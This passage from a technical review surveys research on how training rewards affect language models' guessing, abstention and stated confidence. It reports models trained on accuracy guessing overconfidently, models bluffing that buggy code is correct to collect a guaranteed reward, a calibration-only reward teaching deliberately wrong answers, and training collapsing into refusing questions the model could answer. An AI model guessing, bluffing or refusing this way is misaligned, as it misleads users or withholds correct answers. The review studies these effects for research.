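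The same paper compares two smaller OpenAI models. The first two rows show their answers to the plain questions, and the last two show their answers when the prompt said that abstaining would earn nothing.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
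| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from caution and not from knowing less. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right, close to the 10% in the imaginary test.

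### Abstention before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song provide the most direct evidence on accuracy rewards in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They trained four small models with an accuracy reward on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems missing a necessary number. They prompted the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know.

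Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Across three sets of unanswerable questions, the four trained models abstained at most 9% of the time in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and 16% in the other. One of the three sets contained factual questions, so the habit of answering instead of abstaining was not limited to mathematics.

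Every training problem in these runs had an answer, so the models never lost a reward for abstaining on an unanswerable question. They must have carried over what they learned on answerable ones. Most of them rarely abstained even before training, so their abstention rates could not fall much. The test counted an abstention only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a model that pointed out the missing number and then filled one in counted as answering.

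*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention more broadly, as avoiding a definite answer. The researchers used a language model to label each response, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The 20 datasets include questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. The researchers tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Training the models to imitate written answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, increased appropriate abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, reduced it.

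Kirichenko and colleagues also found that, on questions where models should abstain, two reasoning models did so 24% less often on average than the chat models they came from. This better-known figure is weaker evidence about the reward, because both models, s1.1 and a distilled version of R1, learned by imitating written reasoning. Given arithmetic problems with the opening text removed, the models often invented the missing facts. They expressed doubt more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

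More recent models show a similar gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with their chat versions and attributes the fact that the reasoning models are worse at abstaining to their reasoning training. These models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

### Does the reward itself cause overconfidence?

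Accuracy rewards can also worsen calibration, as Damani and colleagues found with ordinary reinforcement learning using a binary reward. They attribute this to the reward not penalising guesses. Researchers disagree about whether the reward favours overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) calls overconfidence a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for correctness. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a correctness-only reward favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence.

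These claims are compatible if they refer to different kinds of confidence. For the patient with a 60% chance of condition A, the policy that earns the most reward answers "A" every time. Measuring confidence by how often the samples agree then gives 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time. But an accuracy reward doesn't depend on any confidence the model writes next to its answer, so other parts of training can raise or lower that stated confidence.

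### Scores on a test that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives 0 for declining to answer. Net scores range from −100 to 100. Leading models scored only slightly above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the benchmark, launched it in November 2025. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had positive scores, with Gemini 3 Pro highest at 13.

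Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the rise.

Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. That figure and its net score imply that about 12% of its answers are wrong, so it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, but neither is among the top three on net score, so each must answer fewer than about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

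Which of these profiles looks better depends on the size of the penalty. If each error cost 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's answers would score about 43, and a model with a hallucination rate of 4% and an accuracy of 50% would beat it. But a low hallucination rate is not enough, because a model that knows little can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

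Ranking models by net score instead of accuracy can also change which one comes first. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third on net score with 20, which implies that 37% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score, 33.

Some developers report similar measures. Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that subtracts a point for each error, so guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. OpenAI reports abstentions and errors on SimpleQA separately, and in its written guidelines for model behaviour it ranks expressing uncertainty above giving a confident answer that may be wrong. Readers can't tell from published scores what reward a company used in training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists AA-Omniscience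 in its chapter on responsible AI. Kalai and colleagues warn that such tests will change little while the main benchmarks still count only correct answers. GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are scored this way, remain in use.

### Other causes, and the case for a guess

Training on human preferences may explain part of the overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites DeVilling's argument that this training rewards fluent assertion over justified claims. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kalai and colleagues reproduce that comparison, but it fits DeVilling's explanation at least as well as theirs. In the Tülu models, however, preference training mostly increased abstention. The sharpest drop in abstention on questions with missing context came earlier, when the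 models were trained to imitate written answers. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that such effects depend on the training data and the objective.

Developers may also not train on these benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues reply that scores still influence which data, designs and models a developer chooses. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much guessing this influence causes. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined most SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy than its predecessor, which is a counterexample to any strong version of the claim. The objection is weaker for accuracy rewards used in training, where Shi and colleagues directly observed models losing their tendency to abstain.

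Finally, users may want a guess. A wrong answer matters little to someone choosing a restaurant but may matter a great deal to someone checking the weight limit of a lift, and few people say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that is too cautious withholds correct answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain when the supplied documents did not contain the answer. It attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that the fine-tuned version declined.

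A model can also hedge instead of giving a single answer or saying "I don't know", for example by replying "probably A, but B is possible". A grader may give that reply full credit when the patient has A, so accuracy grading discourages abstention more than hedging.

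## What happens when training pays for "I don't know"

Developers can also train models with the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. The resulting ternary reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a mistake.

An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of (1 + λ)p − λ, so answering beats abstaining only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This is known as Chow's rule. The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and about 82% for λ = 4.5. For the patient with condition A, B or C, the best policy answers "A" or abstains, depending on λ. It never answers "B" or "C", so a ternary reward can bring back "I don't know" but not the minority labels.

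In the earlier GRPO group of four abstentions and four guesses, a ternary reward with λ = 1 changes each abstention's advantage from −0.38 to +0.38 when one guess is right. When all four guesses are wrong, each abstention has an advantage of +1 and each guess −1, whereas both previously had an advantage of zero.

### Fewer errors and fewer correct answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with GRPO. One version of each model received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The other received the ternary reward with λ = 1. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

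| Model | Before training | Correctness only | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

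Rewarding only correctness nearly eliminated abstention. Models trained with the ternary reward made over 60% fewer errors than the untrained models, but gave fewer right answers than models trained with the correctness reward. For Llama with documents, right answers were 7.8 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward, and wrong answers were 28.9 points lower. If its other answers stayed the same, about 21% of the answers it replaced with abstentions would have been right, well below the 50% threshold for answering.

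Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for wrong answers. They first stated it in the prompt, but 11 leading models of the time typically abstained on less than 1% of questions even when the penalty was 100 points. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model answered about 15% of the puzzles wrongly and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

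Higher penalties had stranger effects. At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, the model eventually abstained on everything, which gives a reward of 0. The model trained at λ = 10 gets an average reward of 0.559 with a penalty of 20 per mistake, so training at λ = 20 missed a much better policy.

Mohamadi and colleagues saw a smoother trade-off when they trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%.

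In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the penalty at 1 and varied a, the reward for abstaining. The model should then answer when p is above (1 + a)/2. They trained two small models on medical questions with four options.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
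| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points may be chance. With four options, the most likely one always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so abstaining for a reward of −0.5 never has a higher expected reward than answering, and neither model abstained at that setting. Granite abstained on every question when the reward for abstaining was 0.3. This earned it 0.30 per question, only slightly less than the 0.32 or so that the version trained with an abstention reward of 0 would have earned under the same rule.

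The starting model mattered as much as the reward. On mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training, so about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, it abstained 81% of the time after training with the same reward.

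### How hard questions can silence easy ones

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how a model can learn to refuse questions even when answering them would earn more reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ = 4.5, and abstaining earns 0. A model would get half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 20% of the time. Answering is worth 0.45 on an easy question and −3.40 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns an average of 0.225 across all questions, compared with −1.475 for answering everything.

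Let the model answer a question with probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a logit. A small change in v changes π by π(1 − π) times as much, so the slope of the training objective with respect to v is

π(1 − π) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m is the expected reward for answering, v₀ is the reference model's logit and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor π(1 − π) multiplies both the reward term and the penalty term. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 at 0.01%. As the model stops answering, both the reward's push towards answering easy questions and the penalty's pull back towards the reference model shrink towards zero.

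If each question had its own logit, this would only slow training. The easy questions' logits would still rise, the hard ones' would fall, and with a small β nearly all would end up on the correct side of Chow's threshold. But a language model uses the same weights for every question. The hard questions lower its general tendency to answer much more strongly than the easy ones raise it, so it begins to refuse both. It would answer the easy questions again if it learned to tell them apart from the hard ones, but a model that almost never answers gets very little training signal for learning this.

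In this analysis, collapse can occur only if answering every question loses points on average, meaning average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ). The questions must also share an internal signal with a limited range, and the model must sometimes abstain during training. With λ = 1, collapse would not occur in the example, because average accuracy is 55%, above the 50% threshold.

The KL penalty does not prevent total refusal, because a model that refuses everything has a finite KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model answers 88% of questions of both kinds, the divergence is log(1/0.12), or 2.12. At a β of 0.04, that subtracts 0.08 from the score, while the reference model's answers lose about 1.30 on average. A penalty averaged over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's would keep the answer rate above zero. Developers could miss the collapse, because the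 average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress.

GRPO adds a different problem because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel out the size of the penalty. Suppose seven of eight samples abstain and one answers. If the answer is right, its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong, its reward is −4.5, but the group's standard deviation is also 4.5 times as large as when the answer is right, so its advantage is −2.65. When answers are this rare, training makes answering more likely if p is above 50%, whatever the value of λ.

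For a question that the model would get right 70% of the time, a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice. Training makes the model answer less often while answers are common but more often once they are scarce, so it settles at an answer rate of roughly one over the number of samples in the group. Discarding groups with identical rewards and drawing new ones doesn't prevent collapse, because the average push per sample stays the same.

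### Collapse in trained models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used a mix of easy and hard factual questions on which a model would lose points by answering everything. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. They used an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation.

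In all three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering across 500 easy held-out questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000, which shows that the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the refusals on the easy ones. At the end of a collapsed run, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty's gradient was nearly zero, as the equation predicts.

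The single run of the larger model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed close to total refusal for about 6,000 more. It then began answering easy questions again, reaching a median probability of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. Collapse is therefore not always permanent, but developers may stop training before the model recovers. Mohamadi and colleagues stopped their runs on the logic puzzles at 312 steps, and Jha and colleagues stopped theirs at 500. Che and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and to apply the threshold only when people use it.

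*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar collapse in a maze. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, c for going to a safe square that was easy to reach, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. With c = 0.4, the agent trained with GRPO soon learned to go to the safe square every time. The same happened with RLOO, a related algorithm, at every tested value of c from 0.3 up. At c = 0.1 the agent stopped using the safe square, and at 0.2 it still reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving.

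Their remedy maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

The slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P, so the push towards success no longer fades as success becomes rare. The logarithms also change which policy is best. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the best policy always attempts when p is at least c, as under Chow's rule. When p is below c, it still attempts a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, which is one time in four when c is 0.8 and p is 0.2.

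Arora and colleagues trained language models this way, with a different instruction in the prompt for each of five values of c. On AIME problems, raising c from 0 to 0.8 (equivalent to λ = 4) reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. Mohamadi and colleagues had less success when they trained one model for several penalties with an ordinary ternary reward. Its abstention rate varied by 8 points between penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

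### When the safe option is a claim

A false claim, instead of an abstention, can be the answer that earns a guaranteed reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to say whether a Python program is correct. Tests can reveal a bug but cannot prove that there are none, so a model received a reward of b whenever it answered "correct", whether or not the program had a bug. It received r for answering "buggy" only if it supplied an input on which the program failed.

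In one example, a function should compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression as a + (n − 1)d, but the researchers changed the 1 to a 2. For a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the altered function returns 7 instead of 9. A model that supplies this input receives a reward of r. A model that wrongly calls the function correct, which the paper calls a bluff, receives b.

If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, the average reward for an attempt is pr. In a GRPO group that contains both attempts and bluffs, training favours the attempts when pr > b. Chow's rule is a special case of this condition. Adding λ to every ternary payoff makes abstaining worth λ and a right answer worth 1 + λ, so the condition becomes p > λ/(1 + λ).

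Bottman and Oblomkov trained two code models at several ratios. They measured p before reinforcement learning and omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of buggy programs that each model labeled buggy, then the percentage of correct programs that it labeled correct.

| pr/b | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 / 80 | 65 / 74 |
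| 0.95 | 0 / 100 | 3 / 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 / 97 | 49 / 94 |
| 2 | 74 / 79 | 66 / 78 |
| 3 | 93 / 45 | 87 / 52 |

Just below 1, both models almost stopped reporting bugs. At 1.25, the Qwen model's reporting rate also fell to 0% at first and was still recovering when training ended. The simple comparison leaves out the correct programs, and training on those makes the verdict "correct" more likely on buggy programs too. This effect fades once nearly all samples for the correct programs agree, because groups with identical rewards produce no update. When the researchers trained the Qwen model at 1.25 on buggy programs alone, it reported 92% of bugs at step 10, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But by step 30, it called every correct program buggy.

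A high ratio can cause the opposite error, making the model overuse "buggy", the verdict that accuracy training neglects. The reward for finding bugs also makes that verdict more likely on correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov used gradients measured before training to predict that this effect would start to outweigh the correct programs' own influence at a ratio of about 2.2. The results at ratios of 2 and 3 are consistent with that prediction, although each comes from a single run per model.

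### Improving before the attempts disappear

Training can also change p. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this with a logic task in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model receives a reward of b for saying that the conclusion follows, even without a valid proof. It receives a reward of r for saying that the conclusion doesn't follow only if it also lists everything that does.

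With pr/b at 0.95, honest verdicts became less common in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. Practice had raised p from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted pr/b above 1 before honest verdicts died out. In a control, honest verdicts were rewarded at random 77% of the time, whether or not the list was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model could not increase it by producing more valid lists, and the rate of honest verdicts collapsed in all four runs. At a pr/b of 0.80, the rate also collapsed in the runs where the reward depended on a valid list.

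This suggests rewarding valid attempts generously at first and reducing that reward once the model has improved. On a harder version of the task, p started at 0.66, and the final rewards gave a ratio of 0.92. Three models trained on those rewards from the start gave honest verdicts in 20% to 47% of cases after 160 steps. The researchers then trained the same starting model by rewarding it only for valid proofs and lists, which raised p to 0.77. At that value, the final rewards gave a ratio of 1.07, and three further runs ended with honest verdicts in 78% to 82% of cases.

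The collapsed models' internal activations still distinguished the two kinds of case. On the easier version, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the activations before reinforcement learning, and it was still good at separating the cases after the collapse.

### Which runs collapse

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to abstain on school arithmetic problems, 70% of which it answered correctly. The table compares those runs with three others. For those three, the table gives the accuracy of a version trained without a reward for abstaining.

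| Task | Accuracy | Threshold | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 70% | 65% | 3% |
| School arithmetic | 70% | 75% | 6% |
| School arithmetic | 70% | 90% | at least 99% |
| Logic puzzles, λ = 20 | 84% | 95% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics, λ = 10 | 89% | 91% | 34% |
| Factual questions, Llama without documents | 37% | 50% | 48.5% |

In the arithmetic runs, the model's behaviour on one question depended heavily on the other questions. At the 90% threshold, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At thresholds below its average accuracy, it still answered most of the problems on which Chow's rule calls for abstention. At 75%, it kept answering because its accuracy rose above the threshold within 40 steps.

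The sweep by Jha and colleagues fits the same pattern. Granite's accuracy was 47% before training, and its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen's accuracy was 68%, above all four thresholds, and it kept answering most questions.

But some models avoided collapse even with average accuracy below the threshold, as the last two rows of the table show. This is consistent with Che and colleagues' claim that low average accuracy is necessary for collapse but not sufficient. They suggest that *TruthRL* succeeded because carefully chosen or document-supported questions may have kept average accuracy above 50%. But without documents, Llama got only 37% right even after training on correctness, so this explanation seems unlikely unless the training questions were much easier than the test questions. More likely, the models could tell easy questions from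 hard ones well enough to keep answering the easy ones. Che and colleagues' models had to commit to answering or abstaining in their first token, before any reasoning, which may have made the distinction harder.

A penalty of 1 also avoids the distortion from GRPO's division, because the threshold is already 50%. *TIAR* (2026), which Che and colleagues also count as a success, starts from the same penalty but makes the reward for abstaining depend on the model's accuracy on each question. If the accuracy is p, abstaining earns 1 − 2p and answering earns 2p − 1 on average. Abstaining is still better only when p is below 50%, but the difference between the two rewards is twice as large as with a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining.

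### Abstaining without training for it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, propose training a model only to answer correctly, then using a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to withhold. Raising or lowering the confidence threshold changes how many questions the system answers, without retraining the model.

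Zhang and colleagues set each method's confidence threshold so that both methods answer the same share of questions, then compare the error rates among the answers given. Raw error rates can't show which method abstains better, because they also depend on how many questions each model answers. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right makes fewer errors than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

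The comparison covered three models and three sets of factual questions. One of the confidence estimates came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. When all of them answered the same share of questions, 26.9% of the answers from *TruthRL* with a reward of 0 for abstaining were wrong, compared with 31.5% for the original models with a probe and 26.0% for accuracy-trained models with a probe.

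The accuracy-trained models made fewer errors than *TruthRL* in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of *TruthRL* with different abstention rewards. Their average advantage was 1.5 percentage points, but all of it came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, *TruthRL* was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. The method therefore roughly matches abstention training and is easier to adjust. In theory, raising *TruthRL*'s abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the confidence needed to answer from 25% to 75%, but the share of questions answered varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

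Zhang and colleagues also found that *TruthRL*'s advantage over the original models came mostly from better answers. When *TruthRL* abstained, the original model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. The figure was about the same, 84.6%, for a method that withholds the original model's answers when several samples disagree in meaning.

Training on accuracy damaged some signs of uncertainty. In Llama-3.1-8B, confidence estimates based on the model's own outputs often became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted after training was still fairly reliable, so the model's activations still contained much of the information even when its outputs revealed less of it. Fitting a probe requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

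The approach also depends on being able to withhold an answer after the model has produced it. That works for factual questions, but it is too late once an agent has deleted a file or hit a wall in Arora and colleagues' maze, so the agent has to decide whether to stop before it takes the action.

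## Rewarding a stated confidence or a stated distribution

A model can also answer every question and state how likely its answer is to be right. A doctor who reads "A, 60%" learns that a patient with these notes has something other than A four times in ten, which the doctor could not learn from "A" or "I don't know".

Damani and colleagues train models to do this with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

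c − (q − c)²

A right answer at 60% confidence earns 1 − 0.16, or 0.84, and a wrong one earns −0.36. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The table applies this formula to the patient with condition A, B or C.

| Output | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| A, 60% | 0.36 |
| A, 100% | 0.20 |
| B, 30% | 0.09 |
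| C, 10% | 0.01 |
| An answer known to be wrong, 0% | 0 |

Because p² rises with p, the best policy still gives the most common answer in the labels every time. RLCR therefore doesn't bring back B or C. The stated confidence lets a reader tell 60/30/10 from 98/1/1, but not from 60/20/20, because it covers only A.

### When a wrong answer would earn more

Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the first c, "A, 60%" would earn −0.24 on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong, stated at 0%, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone can teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

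Adding a reward for correctness solves this problem with the Brier score but not with the log score. With the log score, "A, 60%" would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0. Honest answers would earn a negative reward on average whenever the best one had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the reward for correctness lowers that threshold to about 31%, but no fixed reward removes the problem for very hard questions.

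The reason is that when an answer is stated at 1% confidence, being right earns less than being wrong under the log score, but slightly more under the Brier score. The log score's penalty is 4.6 if the answer is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, a gap larger than the correctness reward of 1. The Brier score's penalties are 0.98 and 0.0001, a gap slightly smaller than that reward.

Che and colleagues found a weakness even in the Brier version. At a stated confidence of 0%, a right answer gains 1 for correctness but loses 1 for the confidence error, so it earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. If a model's stated confidence matches its chance of solving a problem, raising that chance from 0% to 1% adds only 0.0001 to its expected reward. When correctness has a weight of 2 instead of 1, the same improvement adds 0.0101. Che and colleagues prove that any weight above 1 always rewards greater accuracy.

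### Accuracy and calibration after RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 32 responses per question, no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. They trained one set of models on 20,000 HotPotQA questions, some with relevant paragraphs missing, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy followed by expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence.

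| Test | Before training | Accuracy reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 39.7% / 0.53 | 63.0% / 0.37 | 62.1% / 0.03 |
| Six other question sets, same models | 53.3% / 0.40 | 53.9% / 0.46 | 56.2% / 0.21 |
| Mathematics, separately trained models | 56.1% / 0.39 | 72.9% / 0.26 | 72.7% / 0.10 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy on the tasks it was used for. The model trained on accuracy got 63% of the HotPotQA questions right, so it would have an error of 0.37 if it claimed 100% confidence every time. It had not been trained to state a confidence, though, and the researchers added a request for one after its answer.

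Most of RLCR's gain came from lowering confidence overall. The average squared error of the stated confidences on HotPotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy as the RLCR model would have scored about 0.235 by stating 62% confidence every time. The RLCR model also learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, its confidence was higher for the right answer 69% of the time, while the accuracy-trained model did no better than chance.

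A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the accuracy-trained model's answers were right, did nearly as well on HotPotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07. In mathematics it had the same calibration error as RLCR and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (78% against 67%), but developers have to train and run a second large model to use it.

The reward reduced calibration error more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty did. On HotPotQA, prompting the accuracy-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when prompted to skip that analysis, and it then used fewer than half as many tokens.

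Sampling a model repeatedly can show whether its confidences are consistent with one another. If only one answer can be right, the confidences it gives to different answers should add up to no more than 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotPotQA but often higher on other datasets, so the model could express high confidence in answers that contradict each other.

### A confidence report in place of a refusal

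Che and colleagues' remedy for the collapse into abstention also relies on a stated confidence. During training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence, and separate software later withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The training signal for the confidence does not fade, unlike the signal when abstaining is an action, because the slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. A model that reports 10% confidence on questions it gets right 90% of the time is pushed strongly towards higher confidence, even if its confidence rarely clears the threshold.

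That push must also work below the threshold. Che and colleagues simulated a version of the Brier score that gave the same reward to every confidence below the threshold. The model's confidence fell to the threshold and stayed there, because nothing below the threshold could push it back up.

In another simulation, each mistake lost 4.5 points, and the best policy answered 46.9% of the questions. The policy trained to abstain answered none. The policy trained to report its confidence answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible score.

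Tests on language models used the same mix of easy and hard questions that had made abstention-trained models refuse nearly everything, with a weight of 2 on correctness. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions above the threshold rose from 47% to 78–81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of easy questions above the threshold and 94% accuracy.

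A small linear classifier estimated these models' confidence from their internal activations rather than from anything they wrote. The classifier's limits explain why the smaller model still fell short on questions it nearly always got right. The results support training a confidence estimate alongside the answers, but they don't show that a written confidence such as "60%" would work equally well.

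### Subtracting the stated probability

A confidence in A doesn't specify how the remaining 40% divides between B and C. Typed decision models take a text, a question and a list of options, and return the whole distribution, with a probability for each option, without writing any text. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the company TypeSafe announced a commercial model of this kind, Jev, in September 2026 and calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions.

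TypeSafe has not published the method, but Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, explain the reward in an open reimplementation. The model samples an option a according to its own probabilities p, and the reward is

(1 if a is correct, otherwise 0) − p_a

If the model gives A a probability of 60%, the reward for sampling A is 0.4 when A is correct and −0.6 when it isn't. The expected reward for sampling option a is q_a − p_a, where q_a is the share of patients for whom a is correct and p_a is the model's stated probability. The table shows the expected rewards for three sets of stated probabilities when the shares are 60/30/10.

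| Stated probabilities (A/B/C) | Sampling A | Sampling B | Sampling C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/5/5 | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| 60/30/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 34/33/33 | +0.26 | −0.03 | −0.23 |

The expected reward is negative for an option the model overstates and positive for one it understates. At the true shares, all three options have an expected reward of zero, so the average update is zero. A plain accuracy reward would still favour A at that point.

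To see the link with the Brier score, start from the ordinary policy gradient, which averages each sample's reward times the slope of its log probability. Since p_a times the slope of log p_a is simply the slope of p_a,

Σ p_a (q_a − p_a) ∇log p_a = Σ (q_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − q_a)²

The last sum is how much a wrong report raises the expected Brier loss. The average update therefore moves downhill along half the gradient of the Brier loss, towards the true shares.

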